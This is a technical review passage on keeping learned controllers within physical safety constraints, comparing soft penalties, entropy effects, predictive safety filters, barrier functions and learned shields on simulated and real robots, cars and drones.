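A policy that chooses equally among n actions has an entropy of ln n, the maximum for n actions. A safe policy can choose only among safe actions, so its entropy is limited wherever few actions are safe. In one example, a simulated walker on a grid can move in four directions and has to get past a cliff. The entropy of a safe policy can reach ln 4 ≈ 1.39 away from the cliff, but only ln 3 ≈ 1.10 next to it, where three directions are safe.

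With a temperature of 4, this difference of 0.29 is worth 1.15 in reward, slightly more than the penalty of 1 for an extra step, so a detour away from the cliff can be worthwhile. The effect also reaches states further from the cliff, because actions that lead towards it reduce the entropy available later. At higher temperatures, the most likely path moved further from the cliff and took longer to reach the goal.

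Without entropy, a large enough finite penalty makes the optimal policy the same as under a hard constraint, as with an exact linear penalty. With entropy, no finite penalty does so, because the optimal policy gives every action some probability, including unsafe ones. Massiani and colleagues prove a weaker result. For any positive temperature and any small probability δ, a sufficiently large penalty has three effects:

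- at every state in the feasible set, the policy gives each action that would leave the set a probability of at most δ;
- the policy comes as close as desired to the best policy under the hard constraint;
- if δ is small enough, the policy's most likely action is safe at every state in the feasible set.

After training, the designer can therefore remove the randomness and always apply the most likely action. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, dynamics without random disturbances, and training that finds the exact optimum. It does not cover how much action noise the resulting controller tolerates, which Massiani and colleagues tested by experiment.

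The required penalty rises with the temperature τ. The probability of an unsafe action relative to a safe one is e^(−Δ/τ), where Δ is the difference in their long-term value. Making the unsafe action a thousand times less likely than the safe one requires a Δ of 6.9τ. If τ doubles and Δ stays the same, the unsafe action is only about 32 times less likely.

Delay also raises the required penalty. If a mistake causes failure 100 steps later, a discount factor of 0.95 reduces the penalty's weight in that decision to 0.6% of its full value, so the penalty has to be about 170 times larger. For the car, a penalty that starts as soon as the stopping distance exceeds the distance to the wall would avoid the delay, but the designer would have to know the edge of the feasible set. Very large penalties can also make neural-network training unstable.

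### Tests with action noise

Massiani and colleagues trained policies for a simulated pendulum and a simulated one-legged hopping robot without action noise, using 25 random seeds at each temperature. The pendulum starts upright and earns more reward the closer it gets to a lean of 40 degrees. Its motor is too weak to hold it at that angle, so the reward draws it towards the edge of the feasible set. It fails if it passes 90 degrees. The hopping robot has to stay upright.

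They then applied each policy's most likely action plus random noise, over 100 episodes per policy. The table shows the share of episodes without a failure. "Half" and "full" mean that the noise could reach half or all of the machine's maximum action.

| Temperature | Pendulum, half | Pendulum, full | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, half | Hopper, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 93% | 31% | 0% |
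| 0.2 | 96% | 0% | 92% | 35% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 42% | 100% | 54% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 63% | 100% | 92% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 61% | 89% | 83% | 48% |

Without noise, the pendulum did not fail at any temperature. All its policies had the same failure penalty, so the penalty alone does not explain why only some tolerated noise. At low temperatures, the pendulum leaned close to the edge of the feasible set and moderate noise pushed it over, whereas at higher temperatures it stayed more upright and had room to recover. The soft constraint was therefore as fragile as a hard one when the policy kept no margin.

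The extra robustness reduced the reward. The pendulum stayed further from its target angle, and the hopper moved more slowly. In some high-temperature runs, the hopper stood still, which still earned a reward for staying upright. The hopper's results varied widely between seeds, and at a temperature of 1.0 it failed in 11% of episodes even without noise. Massiani and colleagues attribute the variation to training runs that found poor solutions.

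Entropy is also an indirect way to set a margin. It depends on how many actions are safe, not on how large the real disturbances are, so the designer has to test which temperature is sufficient. Liu and colleagues found that entropy gave no protection against observation errors chosen to cause violations.

### Arguments for and against soft limits

Soft limits can let a controller trade safety for reward. This happens with a quadratic penalty and with a linear one whose weight is too low. In the example with ρ = 1, the violation is permanent even without a disturbance. In theory, an exact penalty prevents this trade wherever the hard problem has a solution. In operation, the trade can still occur, because a learned policy may not be optimal and a planner may reach a state whose multiplier exceeds the weight.

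Weights are also hard to set because they have no direct physical meaning. *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings* (2026) points out that the same slack weight leads to different temperature violations in different weather, buildings and heating systems. Similarly, in the small example with a quadratic weight of 9, moving the target from 2 to 5 raises the violation from 0.1 to 0.4. The paper's alternative is to let the user specify the permitted violation directly, in degrees multiplied by hours.

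*On the Effect of Constraint Softening on the Stability and Performance* recommends softening performance limits because hard ones can cause instability, but it observes that designers usually choose the degree of softening by trial and error. According to *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control*, a linear penalty can lose exactness if its weight is too small, while a large weight may be detrimental.

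When the weight is above the exact threshold, the controller will not trade a violation for better performance as long as a safe plan exists, and doubling the weight changes nothing. This addresses the more basic objection that some violations, such as hitting a person, should never be open to such a trade. The weight does affect the controller's choice of action once no safe plan exists. A hard constraint does not avoid that decision, because it leaves the choice to whatever fallback the designer has provided.

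The objection is stronger when the controller must choose which constraint to violate. If a car can avoid a pedestrian only by leaving the road, the outcome depends on the relative sizes of the weights, which the designer may never have considered in that light. An explicit order of priorities, as in the method of Quan and colleagues, at least makes the decision visible in advance.

Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, recommend hard constraints where a single violation would be catastrophic, as with collisions, aircraft orientation or power grid voltage. They add that hard constraints need an accurate model and an optimisation problem that has a solution, and that the designer must accept cautious behaviour. They consider soft constraints suitable for exploration in simulation, for limits that express preferences, and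 for violations from which the machine can recover, such as going slightly too fast.

They recommend soft penalties during training and a hard safety filter during operation. In the work they reviewed, controllers with hard filters typically had violation rates at or near zero in operation, compared with 1–10% for methods that only changed the reward. They caution that the rates are not directly comparable because the studies used different tasks and measures. The filters also benefit from a model, which many reward-based methods lack.

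A hard filter can become infeasible after an unexpected disturbance. Kushwaha and Biron describe a hybrid filter that enforces the barrier condition when it can and otherwise relaxes it with a penalty that depends on the state. The slack gives the filter an action to apply, but guaranteeing that the machine returns to safety requires a further condition on how the slack shrinks over time.

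## Predictive safety filters and recovery after a violation

A relaxed one-step filter always has an action to apply, but it does not check whether that action leads back to safety. A predictive safety filter plans several steps ahead and accepts an action only if a safe plan can follow it. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) extends this kind of filter so that it also brings the machine back to safety after a violation.

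### Checking an action against a plan

At every time step the policy proposes an action uπ. The filter then searches for a plan u(0), …, u(N−1) that minimises |u(0) − uπ| under five conditions:

- the plan starts at the measured state;
- each later state follows from the model;
- every action stays within the limits of the hardware;
- every planned state satisfies the hard constraint;
- the last planned state lies in a terminal set.

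The terminal set is a small invariant set for which the designer already has a safe controller, such as the states in which a car is parked. The filter applies only u(0) and solves the problem again at the next step. If some safe plan begins with the policy's action uπ, the filter leaves that action unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes the closest action that begins a safe plan.

In this example, the car travels at 10 m/s, its brakes can slow it at 5 m/s², the time step is 0.1 seconds and the policy never brakes. A filter that only checked the distance after the next step would let the car continue until it was less than a metre from the wall. Even under full braking, it would then hit the wall at about 9.5 m/s. A predictive filter with 25 steps must find a plan that ends with the car stopped. Coasting for one step covers 1 metre, and stopping then takes another 10, so the filter accepts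 coasting only from 11 metres or more. At 10.5 metres it applies a deceleration of about 2.5 m/s², the gentlest that still leaves room to stop.

A barrier filter can do the same in one step if its designer has worked out the stopping distance and built it into the barrier function. The predictive filter finds the stopping distance by planning, which requires a terminal set. The short-horizon planner of Yang and colleagues crashed because it lacked one.

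The horizon limits the certified set. The brakes can remove 12.5 m/s within the 2.5-second horizon, so at 13 m/s the filter finds no valid plan, even if the wall is 100 metres away. A longer horizon or a larger terminal set would solve this.

Schoellig and colleagues compare predictive filters with reachability analysis, which computes the largest safe set in advance on a grid of states. With 100 grid points per state variable, the grid has 10,000 points for two variables and a trillion for six. A predictive filter avoids that calculation but has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. This problem is easy to solve when the model and constraints are linear. For a nonlinear model it is generally nonconvex, so a solver may fail to find a safe plan even when one exists.

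### Why one safe plan leads to the next

The filter checks a limited number of steps, yet its guarantee covers unlimited time. The argument reuses the old plan:

1. The filter finds a safe plan and applies its first action.
2. If the model is correct, the machine moves to the second state of the plan.
3. From there, the remaining actions still satisfy the constraint and still end in the terminal set.
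4. The controller for the terminal set supplies one more action, which keeps the state in that set.
5. The machine therefore has a complete safe plan at the new step, and the argument starts again.

The filter may choose a different plan at the new step, because the old one is needed only to show that a valid plan exists. The argument doesn't depend on the policy, so even an untrained neural network can propose the actions.

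The second line fails under a disturbance that the model leaves out. In the earlier example, a gust raised the car's speed to 10.2 m/s when it was 10 metres from the wall. The old plan ends 40 centimetres past the wall and no other plan stops the car sooner, so the filter has no action to return. The filter also has no action to return if a steep descent raises the car's speed to 13 m/s far from the wall, even though the car could easily stop in time.

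Robust and stochastic versions of the filter tighten the constraints, but Wabersich and Zeilinger point out that a disturbance larger than assumed, or from a different distribution, can still leave these filters without a feasible plan.

### Why plain softening may not bring the machine back

The obvious fix is to add slack variables. Wabersich and Zeilinger first describe a simple version with two stages. The first stage finds the plan with the smallest total slack, without regard to the policy. The second allows each planned step the slack it had in that plan and finds the action closest to the policy's proposal. Inside the certified set, the slack is zero and the result is the same as with hard constraints.

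Outside the certified set, this filter always has an action, but the total slack may not decrease. Suppose someone has pushed a robot into a corner, and a forbidden strip of floor separates it from its dock, which is the terminal set. Every plan that ends in the dock crosses the strip, and each crossing needs a slack of 1 for one step, so the total slack is the same whether the robot crosses at step 3 or step 10. The optimiser can therefore postpone the crossing at every new step, so the robot may never return to its dock.

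Wabersich and Zeilinger remove this freedom by tightening the constraint a little more at each planned step:

g(x(i)) ≤ −Δ(i) + ξ(i), with Δ(0) = 0 and Δ(i) increasing.

Here ξ(i) is the slack at planned step i. If the tightening grows by 0.005 per step, crossing the strip at step 3 needs a slack of 1.015 and crossing at step 10 needs 1.05. The earliest crossing now needs the least slack, provided the robot's corner is far enough from the strip to satisfy the tightened limit while the robot waits.

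Unlike the tightening against bounded disturbances, this tightening is meant to increase the penalty for delay. Even a very small increment is enough, and it does not have to match the size of any disturbance.

### The predictive barrier function

The plan may also be too short to reach the terminal set. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore describe that set with a barrier function of its own, hf. They reverse the sign used so far, so hf is zero or less inside the terminal set and positive outside. In a larger region around the set, some allowed action must always lower hf. The filter then computes

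hPB(x) = minimum of αf × ξ(N) + Σ |ξ(i)|,

where the sum runs over steps 0 to N − 1, ξ(N) is the amount by which hf exceeds zero at the end of the plan, and αf is a weight. The limits on the actions stay hard. The value hPB is zero if a plan exists without any slack, and it grows with the violation that the best plan still contains.

To prove that hPB falls from one step to the next, they reuse the old plan once more:

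1. The slack at the current state drops out of the sum, because that state is now in the past.
2. Every other planned state comes one step closer, where the limit is slightly looser, so its slack shrinks if it was not already zero.
3. If the plan ended outside the terminal set, one extra action lowers hf and with it the terminal slack.
4. The old final state now counts as an ordinary planned state and may add a violation. The weight αf has to be large enough for the fall in terminal slack to outweigh it.
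5. The best new plan has at most the total of the reused plan.

For example, if the old final state can add at most 2, and the terminal slack falls by at least 0.01 whenever that state adds anything, a weight above 200 is enough.

The total therefore falls at every step and either reaches zero or converges to it. The function hPB is itself a barrier function, and it covers at least as large a region as hf. Inside that region, the filter may apply the action closest to the policy's proposal, as long as the plan stays within the calculated slacks.

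Earlier soft-constrained predictive controllers also had stability proofs, but these generally cover convergence to a fixed target. Wabersich and Zeilinger note that such a controller may violate the constraints for longer to approach its target. Their filter only steers the state back to the safe set and leaves the task to the policy.

A step can be less safe than the one before even while the total falls. The robot in the corner, for example, violates nothing until it enters the strip. The theorem also assumes that the machine can undo a violation. A car that overshoots a line painted a metre before a wall by 40 centimetres can reverse. But if the limit is the wall itself, the same equations still describe the car reversing after the overshoot, even though it has already crashed.

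### Two simulated recoveries

Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on two systems. The first was linear and unstable, with two state variables and one action, all limited to between −1 and 1. The horizon was 20 steps, and the tightening grew by 0.005 per step to 0.095. Despite the tightening, the safe set covered almost the whole constraint set. They started the system at the edge of the region where the theorem applies, far outside the constraints, and every run they show converged to the safe set.

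The second system was a car with a target speed of 5 m/s that had to stay within 2 metres of a centreline and within 45 degrees of the centreline's direction. With a horizon of 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds, the filter again brought the car back from the extreme points of the region. The safe set touched the lateral limits only at headings that did not point away from the centreline, which means the filter accounted for the room the car needs to turn.

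These runs began with a violation and then continued without further disturbances. The theorem likewise guarantees that the slack converges to zero only if no further disturbances occur. In the linear example, if the best plan has one remaining violation and ends in the terminal set, the proof guarantees a fall in slack of only 0.005 per step. A disturbance that adds this much slack at every step would cancel the fall. The optimiser often does better than the reused plan, but the proof does not quantify the improvement. Increments of 0.02 would guarantee a fall four times as fast, but they would tighten the constraint at the last step before the terminal set by 0.38, more than a third of the limit.

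Didier and Zeilinger (2024), in *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems*, proved that the state converges to a neighbourhood of the safe set under continuing disturbances, provided they are small enough to keep the state in the region where hPB works. The neighbourhood shrinks as the disturbances get smaller. This is again input-to-state stability, but for a filter that plans ahead and respects the action limits. As in the earlier theorems, the size of the neighbourhood is hard to calculate.

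### Replacing the plan with a neural network

The 2021 filter solves two planning problems at every step. Didier and Zeilinger do this planning in advance by training a neural network ĥ to predict hPB from the state. They chose to predict hPB rather than the filter's actions because hPB changes continuously, while the actions can change abruptly in front of an obstacle.

The filter first predicts the next state under the policy's action. If ĥ is zero or less at that state, the filter allows the action. Otherwise it calculates the largest fall in ĥ that any allowed action can achieve. It then considers the actions that achieve at least a fraction c of that fall and picks the one closest to the policy's action. When no action can lower ĥ, c is 1 and the filter picks the action that raises ĥ least. A solution therefore always exists, which was not guaranteed for the set-based filter when a network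 replaced its barrier function.

The network's error limits how far the machine recovers. If ĥ is wrong by at most e, the proof guarantees progress only where c times the decrease in the exact function exceeds 4e plus the effect of the disturbance. A smaller c makes the filter less intrusive but widens the region around the safe set where errors can cancel progress.

Inside the safe set, hPB is exactly zero, so a slightly positive prediction makes a safe action look unsafe. Didier and Zeilinger deliberately trained networks that were too small for a pendulum task. Inside the safe set, these networks' corrections totaled 9.3 times those of the exact filter. When they trained the network on a version of hPB that is negative inside the safe set, the factor fell to 3.5, and with c = 0.2 it fell to 1.35.

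They also compared the exact filter with an ordinary soft-constrained filter on the pendulum. The ordinary filter did not bring the pendulum back within its limits when the slack penalty was low, but with a high penalty it behaved the same as the filter with the predictive barrier function. Plain softening can therefore work well in practice. In this example, the newer method's advantage is that it gives the designer a proof of recovery instead of a penalty found by trial and error.

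The saving in computing time was largest for a simulated miniature race car, which had to cross an area with nine obstacles at 3 m/s. The original filter needed 500 milliseconds per step on average. The network took 0.26 milliseconds to approve a safe action and 37 milliseconds to correct an unsafe one. The car avoided the obstacles from all five starting positions. But the simulation used time steps of 20 milliseconds, so on this implementation a correction would arrive too late for a real car with the same sampling rate. Preparing the training data took 20 hours on 48 processor cores.

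### Plans that arrive late

A slow filter can still be useful if a faster controller keeps the machine stable in the meantime. *Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement for a four-legged robot. A learned policy turns desired footholds into joint movements 50 times a second, and the filter changes only the footholds, about three times a second.

The filter simulates the planned footsteps with a full physics model. If the simulated robot hits an obstacle, the filter tries hundreds of random variations of the footholds, simulates each one and moves the plan towards those with the best balance of task reward and safety. A learned value function estimates the reward beyond the end of the plan.

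More computation did not always make the robot safer. The table gives simulation results for one of the three optimisers that Shirwatkar and colleagues tested. Contact steps are the time steps in which the robot touched an obstacle.

| Rounds of optimisation | Computing time | Violations in the plan | Contact steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 ms | 12.8 | 29.5 |
| 3 | 259 ms | 9.1 | 28.6 |
| 6 | 639 ms | 6.5 | 45.8 |

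Six rounds produced the safest plans but the most collisions, because the robot had already moved by the time the plan was ready. Extending the horizon from six to eight footsteps had a similar effect, raising contact steps from 29.5 to 40.2.

On the real robot, each plan took about 200 milliseconds with a horizon of six footsteps and about 400 with a horizon of eight, during which the policy acts 20 times. The longer horizon led to gentler corrections, and all the hardware runs succeeded.

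Shield-Loco has no safety guarantee because its constraints enter the objective as penalties, it has no terminal set, and its search can settle on a poor plan. The robot also needs to know the position and shape of every obstacle. Most of the remaining collisions in simulation happened while a leg was swinging or when the policy took an intermediate step, so safe footholds alone did not ensure safe movement.

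### Acting while recovery is still possible

A filter that corrects an action after the controller has chosen it may act too late. *RAYA* (Mahajan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by using the same learned safety signal in two controllers. The signal is a neural network's prediction of the smallest margin the machine will have over the next few moments. One controller plans without the prediction, then uses it to correct the chosen action. The other includes the prediction in the planning problem as a softened constraint.

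The full method, RAYA, also changes the task's priorities. As the predicted margin shrinks, a second learned component puts less weight on less urgent goals, such as a drone's horizontal position, and more on those needed for recovery, such as its tilt. It cannot relax the existing hard constraints, and the softened constraint cannot make a solvable planning problem unsolvable.

Mahajan and colleagues ran 4,200 simulated drone flights in strong wind and 3,000 drives with a small race car on slippery patches for each controller. The table shows how many ended without a failure.

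| Use of the predicted margin | Drone | Car |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | 35.9% |
| Correction after planning | 34.5% | 39.4% |
| Constraint inside the planner | 37.5% | 40.6% |
| Constraint and changed priorities (RAYA) | 40.8% | 48.7% |

Moving the signal into the planner improved the drone's results by 3 percentage points and the car's by about 1. The car gained more from the change of priorities. Most runs still failed, partly because the tests included winds and surfaces close to the machines' physical limits. All the controllers performed about equally in mild wind, and almost all failed in the strongest wind.

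The difference was much clearer on a real 35-gram drone. It had to fly six figure-eights in the airflow of two fans, either with a 3-gram attachment or with the command to one motor cut by 40%. RAYA completed all ten flights, although the drone touched the floor once and recovered. The three other controllers had ten flights each and completed none. The after-the-fact filter found no allowed correction in 93% of its attempts to intervene with the attachment and 98% with the weakened motor.

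Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 75%. The hardware tests also did not include the planner with the learned constraint and unchanged priorities, so they do not separate the effect of the constraint from that of the priorities. The failed corrections do show that a filter can correctly identify a danger and still fail to prevent it. The filter also needs spare control authority, just as the braking car needs spare braking power.

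### Shielding with a learned model

All these planners need a model or a simulator. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) learn the model during training instead. Their method is a form of model predictive shielding, which Schoellig and colleagues describe as a simpler relative of the predictive safety filter. It predicts what would happen if the policy acted once and a fixed backup controller then took over, but it does not search for the best plan.

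The learned model, a Gaussian process, predicts a range of likely states for each step, with wider ranges where it has little data. The shield accepts the policy's action only if all the ranges lie within the constraints and the last one lies inside an invariant set of the backup controller. Otherwise the backup controller acts. The designer has to supply that controller and its invariant set in advance.

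Each accepted action carries a small risk ε(k) that recovery would fail, and the total risk is at most the sum of these. With a risk of 0.0001 per step over 1,000 steps, the bound guarantees that at least 90% of runs stay safe. It assumes that the model's uncertainty is well calibrated and the predicted distributions are close to normal. The calculation also sizes each range with the formula for a single limit, so a plan with several limits and many steps can have a somewhat higher risk than ε(k).

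At the end of training, the shielded policies had no violations on any of the ten tasks, over five training runs each. Violations did occur early in training, before the model was well calibrated. A learned model is least reliable when the system is new, so if a machine must never fail, it needs good data before the shield can protect it.

The shield sometimes greatly reduced performance. On a task where a cart has to balance a pole while moving at a set speed, the shielded policy earned a return of 31. Two methods that only limit expected cost earned 152 and 171, and 98% and 81% of their runs were safe, respectively. A one-legged hopping robot earned the full reward for staying upright, but the shield overrode its learned policy at every step. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the backup controller, whose invariant set was too small for hopping.

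### A critic that predicts failure

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) uses a trained network, the safety critic, instead of a plan during operation. The training data are simulated runs of a walking robot, with each state labelled by whether the robot failed within the next H steps. The critic learns to predict this label as a score h, where 0 means a 50% chance of remaining safe and 2 means 88%. Failures soon after a state count more in training than later ones, because their cause is clearer.

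Further training terms make the score change smoothly and discourage sudden drops along safe runs. Ju and colleagues also train several critics and use the more pessimistic estimates, since a single network can overestimate safety in unfamiliar states.

The filter then applies a barrier condition to the score:

h(next state) ≥ h − η(h − m),

where m is the lowest acceptable score and η is the share of the reserve that the robot may use up in one step. Because this is a single constraint, the closest acceptable action has a formula and needs no solver. Let q be the rate at which the predicted next score changes with the action, and let D be the shortfall, the required next score minus the predicted one. If the relation is close to linear, the corrected action is

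u = uπ + q × D/|q|² when D is positive, and u = uπ otherwise.

Suppose that h is 2, m is 1 and η is 0.2. The next score must then be at least 1.8. If the policy's action leads to a score of 1.3 and q is 0.5, the shortfall is 0.5 and the filter changes the action by 1 unit. The formula does not account for the limits of the motors, and it gives very large corrections when the action has little influence on the score. With q = 0.05, the same shortfall leads to a change of 10 units.

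Ju and colleagues add slack to the condition and scale it with the disagreement between the critics, so the filter allows a larger shortfall where the critics' scores are less certain. If the slack equals the standard deviation of the critics' scores, a standard deviation of 0.1 reduces the shortfall in the example to 0.4 and the correction to 0.8 units. A standard deviation of 0.5 eliminates the shortfall, and the filter leaves the policy's action unchanged.

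Robots are most likely to fail in unfamiliar states, so this choice seems backwards. The adaptive shield of Kwon and colleagues does the opposite and subtracts a margin based on its recent prediction errors. The reason for the choice is that the direction q is also unreliable where the critics disagree, and a large correction in the wrong direction could make a walking robot fall.

The pessimistic score might compensate for the slack. Suppose pessimism lowers each score by one standard deviation. If the robot moves from a familiar state (0.1) to an unfamiliar one (0.5), pessimism lowers the next score by 0.4 more than the current one. This outweighs the slack of 0.1 and makes the condition stricter by 0.32 overall. If both states are equally unfamiliar (0.5), pessimism lowers both scores by the same amount and tightens the condition by only 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, while the slack loosens it by 0.5.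 Under these assumptions, the filter makes it harder for the robot to enter unfamiliar territory but offers little protection once a push has already moved it there.

In simulated tests with action noise, pushes and uneven ground, the four-legged robot succeeded more often with the full method than with either PPO trained under varied physics or PPO with a learned one-step barrier. These comparisons tested the method as a whole, so they do not show whether the slack rule helped. Longer horizons gave earlier warnings, but the critic became harder to train and could be too cautious in new conditions.

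The labels also depend on the policy that produced the runs, so a low score means that this policy tended to fail from similar states, though another controller might not. A high score covers only the next H steps, so without a terminal set, a robot can have a high score at one step and no way to recover a few steps later.
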